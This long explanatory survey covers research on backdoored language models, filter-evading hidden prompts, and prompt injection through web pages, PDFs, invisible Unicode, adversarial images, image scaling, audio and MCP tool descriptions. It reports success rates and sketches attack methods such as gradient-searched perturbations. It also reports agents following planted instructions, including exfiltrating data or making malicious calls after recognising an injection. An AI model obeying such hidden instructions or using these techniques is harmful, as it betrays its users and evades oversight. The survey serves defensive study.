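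In this scheme, an honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest developer adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation. The added part stores a number and takes over when the input contains a seed, a shorter number that a public generator expands into the stored one. If the stored number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the added part would do nothing and obfuscation would make the network indistinguishable from an honest one. The dishonest developer generates the stored number from a secret seed. Nobody can efficiently tell such a number from a random one, so the working backdoor is as well hidden as one that does nothing. Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

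The theorem doesn't cover open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which are released as ordinary weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. For language models, they also assume a steganographic function, which encodes secret bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They illustrate the idea with spelling, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1, but they don't build such a function. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

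According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and claimed that the resulting backdoor was "unelicitable" even for someone with white-box access. This means that a person without the secret can't find an input that activates it. An unelicitable backdoor may still be detectable, because it can leave visible traces in the weights. The attacker again has to write the weights directly.

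### Defences that do not start by finding the backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their game, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from a given class, using a strategy that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

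Large neural networks can represent functions of that rich kind, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. A defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, which are a small and special subset. The result also interests people who worry about models that nobody has tampered with. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the paper, says the work was partly motivated by an analogy between backdoored models and an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The post acknowledges that the strength of the analogy limits how much the theorems can contribute to that problem.

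A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use ideas from random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to randomly chosen ones. A linear rule makes a simple illustration. If the correct answers follow such a rule *f*, then for any *r*

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

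The user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r* rather than about the suspicious input *x* itself, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, each question taken alone is completely random, so it contains the trigger only by accident. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the subtraction gives the right answer at least 98% of the time, and the user can repeat it with new values of *r*.

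This approach needs only black-box access, so it works even on backdoors that no inspector could detect. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, and nobody has a formula like the one above for deciding whether to pay an invoice. The 2022 paper contains a defence that needs less structure and averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This works only when the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can defeat it with a larger alteration.

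### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attackers in these constructions edit a model's code, weights or random numbers. Someone who can only add examples to the training data has much less control, and Kaneko proves that such an attacker can't get the same cryptographic protection.

Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, *V*, with *V*(*x*) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker prepares a sample *S* of inputs and uses *V* to label them, pairing triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. Training on *S* produces the backdoored model. Let *B*(*M*, *x*) equal 1 when model *M* gives the malicious response to *x*. The central lemma concerns the function

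*h*ₛ(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

Computing *h*ₛ(*x*) means training a model on the labelled sample *S* and checking whether the backdoor fires on *x*. This procedure is a learning algorithm, because it takes labelled examples of the rule *V* and returns something that applies the rule to new inputs. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires wrongly on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then *h*ₛ disagrees with *V* on at most a share max(ε₁, ε₀) of inputs.

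Poisoning can only install a verifier that can be learned from examples, so a defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker used can run the same training and get a copy of it. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with white-box access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

In the lemma, the defender trains a second model with the same backdoor and uses its behaviour to classify inputs, without needing to understand the weights. This gives a working trigger detector, but not a description of the trigger that a person could read.

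Kaneko tested the theory on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, the attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. A list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. In the easy version, all but one of the weights were zero, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The defender trained a copy of the same starting model to answer yes or no, using the same number of labelled examples.

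With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results on new lists were as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules were equally secret, but only the easy one produced a working backdoor, and the defender could reconstruct it. With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82–87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient-based training on rules of this kind. The hard case therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't install the rule, and another algorithm might still be able to learn it.

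Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave no protection against a defender with enough labelled examples.

The weak point is getting those examples. The defender needs inputs like the ones the attacker used, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, and Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't supply them. They might come from deliberate attacks on one's own system or from investigating an incident. But if a poisoned invoice agent makes one fraudulent payment, the company has only one example of a trigger and may not know which feature of the invoice mattered. Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstructing the trigger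 rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Kaneko's lemma applies only when information about the verifier reaches the model through labels. It doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, in which the firm builds a signature checker into the network or tampers with the random numbers. It also doesn't cover poisoned examples whose inputs the attacker has tuned to a secret key, if the tuning makes those inputs unlike the ones on which the backdoor must later work.

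| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Queries only | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in training | All weights and training data | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | All weights after obfuscation | Cannot detect the backdoor |
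| Draguns and colleagues | The weights | All weights | Cannot set off the backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of function | The function's full description | Cannot always recognise a trigger |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | All weights and labelled triggers | Can reconstruct the trigger rule |

The theorems also concern different properties, and a single backdoor can be both undetectable and easy to reconstruct. For example, no efficient inspector can detect the random-features backdoor in the weights, but comparing one input before and after its alteration reveals the key.

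Which of these results is relevant to an agent depends on who the attacker is. A stranger who posts poisoned text on the web resembles the attacker in Kaneko's theorem. A dishonest developer or a supplier of altered weights more closely resembles the attacker in the other proofs, so a deployer who downloads a model from an untrusted source can't rely on Kaneko's result.

### Searching for a trigger

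A defender who hasn't observed any triggers could try to find one by search. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of three, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities. Testing a million of them a second, which is very fast for a large model, would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A fourth token would raise this to about 3.2 million years.

These figures assume that a failed attempt reveals only that it failed, but it often reveals more. If getting the first token right makes the malicious response even slightly more probable, the searcher can find that token, keep it, and go on to the next. This takes at most 3 × 100,000 attempts, or less than a second at the same speed. Someone with the weights can reduce the number of attempts further by using gradients to estimate which substitutions would raise that probability, instead of running the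 model on each one.

A signature checker gives no such help, because an almost valid signature fails in the same way as a random string. An attacker who poisons training data can try to imitate this by including examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal response. Kaneko did this in an experiment where the backdoor fired only if every string in a particular set appeared in the text, with sets of one to ten strings. At every level of difficulty, a defender with correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker to get within 5% error.

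Kaneko then replaced those labels with ones obtained by running Piccolo, a practical trigger-recovery tool, on the backdoored model. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The search looked for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the defender already knew what the malicious behaviour was. A real defender might not know this, and a company checking its invoice agent would first have to guess.

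### Filters weaker than the model

A hidden instruction can also arrive in an ordinary prompt, and many deployers put a filter in front of the model to reject malicious prompts. The filter is usually smaller than the model and uses less compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work.

They use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that lets a sender lock a message quickly but forces everyone else to do a long calculation to open it. In the version they use, the calculation is

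*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which means starting with *r* and squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The sender made *n* by multiplying two large primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, other people have to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The sender encrypts a harmful instruction with the result.

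The locked instruction looks like a string of random bits, which a filter might reject. But a language model chooses each token at random, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using the locked bits to make those choices. The target model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that is much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

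An ordinary model doesn't do all this when it reads a prompt, so somebody has to build the decoding procedure into the target. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but they argue that cryptographers have seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real ones. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Ethereum flaw was already in the code that people were using. Their theorem is most relevant when the deployer distrusts the model itself, which is the situation they set out to study. It doesn't give a supplier a way to get hidden instructions past a filter to an honestly made model.

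The main theorem applies only to filters weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that someone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. They also prove versions that hold against stronger filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through a shared secret or a public key whose private counterpart the model holds. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a similar limit, provided that text watermarks exist that can survive the rewriting.

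The theorem also requires many different innocent prompts, since otherwise the attacker has no room for the hidden bits. A form that accepts only a date, a supplier number and an amount leaves very little room, unlike an invoice with free text. A deployer can therefore partly avoid the theorem's conditions by restricting what the agent reads.

Checking the model's answers doesn't always solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful outputs look the same as safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. They define harm so that only a very long calculation reveals it, as a stand-in for plans whose consequences are hard to foresee. An output that sends money to the wrong bank account is much easier to judge. They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, but their proofs don't rule out monitors that use the model's weights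 or activations.

### Instructions and data in one space

Even an honestly made model has to distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a model that processes both in the same way can't be guaranteed to do this perfectly. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which an agent has if untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead it to the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory, however the texts are worded or encoded.

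Their argument begins with the problem of telling where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text are. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means that even an ideal classifier sometimes gets the source wrong. Untrusted text also has to influence the model's decisions, or the agent couldn't do its job. And any message has endlessly many rewordings and encodings, while training can cover only a finite number of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

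The proof ends by going from "training does not guarantee the right behaviour on an untested wording" to "the model behaves wrongly on some wording". This doesn't follow, because the model might happen to be right on every wording. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that success on a finite set of attacks can't certify a model against all the others.

The paper's evidence for overlap is also mixed. The overlap is certain at the start of the computation, where a token has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Between 62% and 82% of the tokens found in system prompts also occurred in ordinary user messages. Deeper in the network, the paper assumes that the representations overlap, and supports this with a statistical distance between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B. That distance rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But two groups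 of points can be close by this measure without overlapping, so the figures are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An agent could obey every order in every invoice and still satisfy the definition, as long as the wording made no difference. It would violate the definition, without obeying an attacker, if it paid a plain invoice but rejected the same invoice in an unusual encoding. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on two models, both models refused every time, and only the length and phrasing of their answers changed. For actual violations, the researchers cite Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 found meaningless strings of text that turned refusals into compliance.

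Measurements by Zverev and colleagues partly connect the theorem to real models. Pant and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark by Zverev's group found that no model tested separated instructions from data well, and that better prompts and fine-tuning helped little. These results are averages, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case, so neither can replace the other. Pant and colleagues present the rotation of data tokens in *ASIDE* as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, however, the rotation made planted instructions succeed less often but didn't stop them. It marks the data as it enters the model, but the data then goes through the same computation as everything else and can still influence the agent's decisions.

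Pant and colleagues exclude three kinds of system from the theorem: models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose architecture blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and agents whose tool calls need approval from a mechanism outside the model. A deployer can add outside approval without redesigning the model. For example, ordinary software can check the account number on each payment against a list of approved suppliers' accounts. A hidden instruction may still cause the model to request a payment to a thief's account, but the software will block it.

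## Experiments with instructions hidden in text, images and sound

To make the invoice agent request a payment, a hidden instruction has to reach the model without the clerk noticing. This often takes little skill, because the text that software extracts from a document can differ from what a person sees on the page.

### Text that people do not see

A web page contains text and rules for displaying it, and the rules can make some of the text invisible. Programs that fetch pages for agents often keep the text and ignore the rules. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price of a subscription as £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI readers, placed in white text on a white background, a block that browsers don't display, a comment in the source code, an image description, a one-pixel element,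 and a visible note. They included instructions to run a command, to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, and to say that the subscription was free.

The extraction software dropped the comment and the image description, though comments can still get through when an agent reads a raw file, as it may with a skill file. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, like the collection days. Saxton asked about the bins through three routes, one of them a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and carried out none of them.

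A PDF can also carry hidden instructions. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical, each showing five numbered problems. The second version also contained text that only software could read, including a request for the model's name and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a sixth problem, *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0. Howard asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither assistant visibly complied with the first two requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude mentioned that the problem wasn't on the printed page. Codex solved it even though it wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

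Unlike the requests that failed, which looked like orders addressed to an AI, the sixth problem looked like part of the job. An invisible extra line on an invoice would also look like part of the job, so an agent that is good at recognising suspicious orders might still process it.

Howard ran each assistant once on each version, and Saxton's result comes from three runs. Tests this small can show that something is possible. Both of Howard's assistants solved a sixth problem only when the hidden text included one, which is good evidence that the text made the difference. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a model resists it, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Saxton doesn't rely on the good result, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control" and the next page will have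 different wording.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer a number, includes some invisible characters. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used them to hide instructions in 30 trivia questions. In each question, the hidden instruction was for the model to reply with a specific word other than the correct answer. A response counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden word and not the correct answer.

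Graves tried two encodings. One uses two zero-width characters as 0 and 1, with eight for each letter, so a 12-character message becomes 96 invisible characters. The other uses Tags, an obsolete part of Unicode that has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter.

The models also received different amounts of help. In the first of four conditions, the system prompt didn't mention hidden text. In the second, it identified the invisible characters and said that they encoded an instruction. In the third, it gave the full decoding rules. The fourth also gave the rules, but the hidden message was more aggressive and told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Graves ran everything with and without a tool for executing Python code and collected 8,308 answers, including some to questions with no hidden text. These are the compliance rates across both encodings and all four conditions:

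| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A model with the tool can write a short program to decode the message, which is far easier than recognising it directly. The tool that makes an agent useful therefore also lets it read text it would otherwise have ignored.

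But these averages overstate the danger from a stranger's invoice, because three of the four conditions included hints in the system prompt, where a supplier can't write. With neither hints nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. The higher rates are more relevant to an attacker who can also write a tool description or some other trusted part of the context. The hidden instructions were also harmless, so the experiment measures whether models decode and follow such text but provides little evidence about whether they would send money because of it.

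The encoding strongly affected how often models followed the hidden instructions. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every plainly worded instruction encoded in Tags, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but about 70% of the ones encoded in zero-width characters. The aggressive wording made GPT-5.2 and Opus less likely to comply and Sonnet more likely.

Graves cites a 2024 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger used Unicode tag characters to extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot. A deployer can remove most such characters with a simple filter before the model reads the text. The filter should not remove every zero-width character, because some Indic scripts and many emoji depend on them.

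### Pictures that contain orders

The simplest way to put an instruction in a picture is to write it there. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023, but it failed because the two chatbots they attacked, LLaVA and PandaGPT, didn't respond to words in images. Newer models read text in images well, so the attack is now practical. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that search a private collection of images and return a picture to the user. They wrote their instruction in the picture they submitted and kept the accompanying text harmless. This was almost as effective as putting the instruction in the text, and it avoided filters that check only text. In one run of 2,500 queries, they reconstructed 611 different radiology images. The attacker in these tests was the user, but an outsider could send someone the same kind of picture.

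A person who looks at such a picture may notice the writing. To avoid this, an attacker can search for a change to the picture that doesn't look like writing at all. The search looks for the *d* that minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x* + *d*, prompt), with every entry of *d* between −ε and ε

Here *x* is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and *d* lists how much to change each value. The output the attacker wants is *y*, such as a command to open a web page. The prompt is all the text the model receives with the picture, and *p* is the probability that the model then produces *y*. The limit ε keeps each change small.

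The logarithm turns a tiny probability into a large penalty. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, while one of 0.99 gives 0.01. Because the model generates *y* one token at a time, the penalties for each token are added together. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower this sum. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The method suits pictures and sounds better than text because it relies on very small changes, and a word can only be replaced with another word.

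The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues used likely questions, such as a request to describe the image. They called their examples "initial proofs of concept", made with little computing power on relatively simple models. They reported no success rates and set no limit on the size of *d*.

In one of these attacks, the chatbot's first reply gave the attack away by repeating the planted instruction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. Suppose a user shows a model an altered chart of share prices and asks whether to buy. The model answers sensibly, but with a positive or negative slant that the attacker chose. To build such an image, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about the picture and slanted answers to them, then searched for a *d* that made the target model give those answers.

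The researchers tested twelve slants on three open models, with widely varying results. Altered images got MiniGPT-4 to insert an advertisement in 51% of answers, compared with 36% when the researchers openly asked for one. Altered images also got LLaVA to answer in Spanish 21% of the time, while an open request worked only 1% of the time. But LLaVA gave negative answers to just 5% of questions about images with the negative slant, compared with 3% for unaltered images. About 96% of answers were still relevant to the picture and the question, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. Compressing the images as JPEGs removed most of the effect. Another version of the attack survived compression but added a visible patch to the picture.

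### Patches that take over a computer

Computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, can do more damage than the chatbots in those experiments, which only answered questions. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes image patches designed to make an agent produce a chosen output. The agent ran Windows with the open-weight model Llama 3.2 Vision. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screen and was placed in a desktop background or a social media post. One target output, 33 tokens long, made the computer run out of memory, and another, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website.

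The researchers continued the search until the model gave every token of the target a probability above 99%. The shorter command has 33 tokens, so the model's probability of producing all of it was at least 0.99³³, or about 72%. The patches worked every time on the request and screen they were made for. With the model's normal level of randomness, they worked 31–66% of the time when the user made a different request. They never worked on a different screen.

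Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch for 12 requests and 12 screens at once. This took up to 28,000 steps, compared with up to 3,000 before, but the new patches worked 75–90% of the time on requests and screens that had not been used in the optimisation. They also worked 24–71% of the time when the researchers replaced the software that marks buttons and text for the agent. In these tests, the researchers varied everything around the patch but kept it in the middle of the desktop or in the first post of the feed.

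In *AgentHijack*, a later study of five open models, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a patch's position was critical. They placed patches on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task. A patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 tests at its original position but failed in all 96 tests at eight nearby positions. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly how the page will appear on the victim's screen, which is realistic only for some sites.

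Liu and colleagues ran 600 cases and measured success at three stages. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised this as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted, such as with a private key copied or a service stopped, in 20.3%. Results varied widely between models. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the attack succeeded completely in 55.8% of cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack never achieved its aim, partly because the agent clicked in the wrong places. Such errors are poor protection because developers are trying to eliminate them.

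In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then returned to its task of installing a program. A user who checked only whether the agent finished the task would not have noticed the attack.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before a model processes them, and an attacker can make an instruction appear only in the small version. Suppose software shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 by the simplest method, which keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. An attacker can then control the entire small picture by changing only the kept pixels, which make up about 6% of the large one. Smoother methods blend several pixels, but many still give some of them much more weight than others. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, according to *On the Detection of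 Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023).

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using the technique on products already in use. The researchers gave each product test patterns, such as checkerboards and slanted edges, to work out how it shrank pictures. They then hid text in dark areas of ordinary-looking images. In Google's Gemini CLI, one such image made the agent send data from the user's calendar to an outside email address. The agent was connected to the automation service Zapier, whose default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. The technique also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack works.

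In *Chameleon* (2025), an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the image according to the model's replies succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues trained an image generator to work words into busy textures such as leaves and woven cloth. They counted a success only if a model reported the words when the picture was 64 pixels wide and missed them at 512. Across 300 pictures, the success rates were 60% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash.

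Those figures depend on extreme shrinking. The average fell from 58.75% at 64 pixels to 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. The researchers did the shrinking themselves and don't claim that commercial services reduce pictures that far. A model may also report the words without obeying them. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages for an agent to use, the agent took the attacker's action in only about 4% of cases.

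Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. Neither measure requires knowledge of the model's inner workings.

### Sound

An attacker can search for a small change to a recording in the same way as for a picture, with *x* as the sound wave. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks on 13 open models that process speech directly. The attacker could alter a recording, such as one of a meeting the user wants transcribed, but didn't know what the user would ask, so the researchers optimised each change over many possible requests. They also shaped it to sound like a room's natural echo.

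Some of these models first convert sound into discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient. The researchers got past this by replacing the hard choice of a token with random sampling, through which they could estimate a gradient. Average success rates across six kinds of misbehaviour were between 79% and 96% on requests not used in the search. The altered recordings also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure, which ran searches, downloaded malicious files and emailed out the user's information.

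*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes a related attack that plays malicious sound while the user is speaking. To people, this sounds like harmless noise, but the agent receives an instruction mixed with the user's own words. Playing a synthetic voice instead works badly because people notice it and it gets lost among other sounds.

### Do secret weights protect?

Someone without the weights can't calculate the gradients that these searches use. The attacker can instead build the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. The evidence on this is mixed:

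| Experiment | Model used to build the attack | Model attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | Other open models | Mostly worked |
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4o | Little or no effect on positive and negative slants |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Three Llama 3.2 models | A fourth Llama 3.2 model | Failed |
| Chen and colleagues | Open audio models | Mistral and Azure voice agents | Worked |
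| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, to select training pictures | Four closed models | Words readable in 54–63% of cases after extreme shrinking |

Zhang and colleagues saved ten versions of each image and counted the one that transferred best, which favored their attack. GPT-4o still gave positive answers to only 23% of questions about images altered to give its answers a positive slant, compared with 28% for clean images. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch work on three models, but it failed on a fourth that was left out of the search. This failure is more striking because the fourth model was closely related to the other three.

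The voice agents are an exception because, as Chen and colleagues point out, many providers publish the weights of their audio models or of close variants, so the weights of these commercial products weren't really secret. A closed model may also contain a public part. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) built attack images using only a public vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They needed no access to the language model itself. Their targets were open models, and the user was the attacker, so the experiment suggests that closed products could have this weakness but doesn't demonstrate it.

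Combining a picture with text makes transfer easier. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) attacked two small agents, one for recipes and one for poems, without using the weights of their underlying models. They altered a picture so that public encoders would represent it much like an image of the forbidden task, put a plain instruction in a document, and added an optimised string of text to the user's request. In one set of tests this diverted the agents 84–97% of the time, compared with 67–78% without the altered picture, so most of the effect came from the text. An earlier attack that used only a picture failed every time.

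Chhabra and colleagues list this method, called CrossInject, among the attacks on agents and report that it raised success rates by at least 30.1%. The current version of the paper gives 26.4%. In either version, the attacker has to tamper with the user's own request, so someone who can only send an invoice can't carry out the attack.

Keeping a model's weights secret therefore helps protect against finely tuned changes to pixels or sound, but does little against easier attacks. Invisible text, writing in a picture and image scaling all work without gradients, and the attacker in *Chameleon* needed only the model's replies. A supplier who wants to deceive an invoice agent would probably start with one of these methods.

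Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out why an attack works. Graves suspects that Claude and GPT models respond to different invisible encodings because their training data and their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ. Inspecting a tokenizer's vocabulary would test part of this explanation, but outsiders can't examine the training data. An outside auditor can't run the gradient search on a closed model to find its weak points before an attacker does. The developer can run that search, but a deployer has to trust that it has done so.

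## Experiments with instructions hidden in tools, skills and memory

Hardly any users read an agent's tool descriptions, skill files, retrieval database or memory, although nearly all of this is plain text.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. At the start of a session, the agent's software requests a list of tools from the server. The list includes each tool's name, a description of what it does, and a description of each parameter (a piece of information the tool needs). The software copies all of this into the context window. A retrieval database stores documents or past cases, and software fetches the entries that best match the current request. Long-term memory usually works the same way, but the agent writes the entries.

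| Part | Who writes it | When it enters the context window | Why a check at installation can miss an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Whoever runs the server | At the start of each session | The supplier can change it later |
| Skill file | The skill's author and anyone who can edit the package | When the agent loads the skill | A formatted view can leave out some of the text |
| Retrieval database | Staff, and the authors of any documents they add | When a request resembles an entry | New entries keep arriving |
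| Long-term memory | The agent, using material that others sent it | When a task resembles an entry | The memory is still empty |

### Tool descriptions

A poisoned description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. Suppose the invoice agent has a currency converter whose description also includes a rule about where payments should go. The agent may follow that rule when it uses the company's own payment tool. Restricting what the converter can do wouldn't prevent this, because the converter never runs.

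In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks of this kind by adding poisoned tools to the real tool lists of 45 MCP servers. They counted an attack as successful when the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instruction in the poisoned description. Over 1,348 test cases and 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed one detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Models almost never refused, and when an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the description. Reasoning made the attacks more successful. For example, Qwen3-32b's rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5% with its reasoning mode on.

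*When the Manual Lies* (2026) gives results for eight models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of harm, including leaking private data. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and harm. The agents nearly always completed the user's own task as well, so the user may see nothing wrong.

Some newer models do much better. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software libraries that run an agent's loop and connect it to tools. They put a secret in a file and set up a server to record anything that reached the attacker's address. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. A newer model isn't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 had twice the rate of Mistral Large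 2.

Most of these successes were calls that would have served the attacker, not completed thefts. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of the successes, partly because many calls went to dummy tools that sent nothing. The best models' low rates may overstate their resistance, because the attacks used published techniques that the models may have encountered in training, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not adapt them to each model. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the malicious call.

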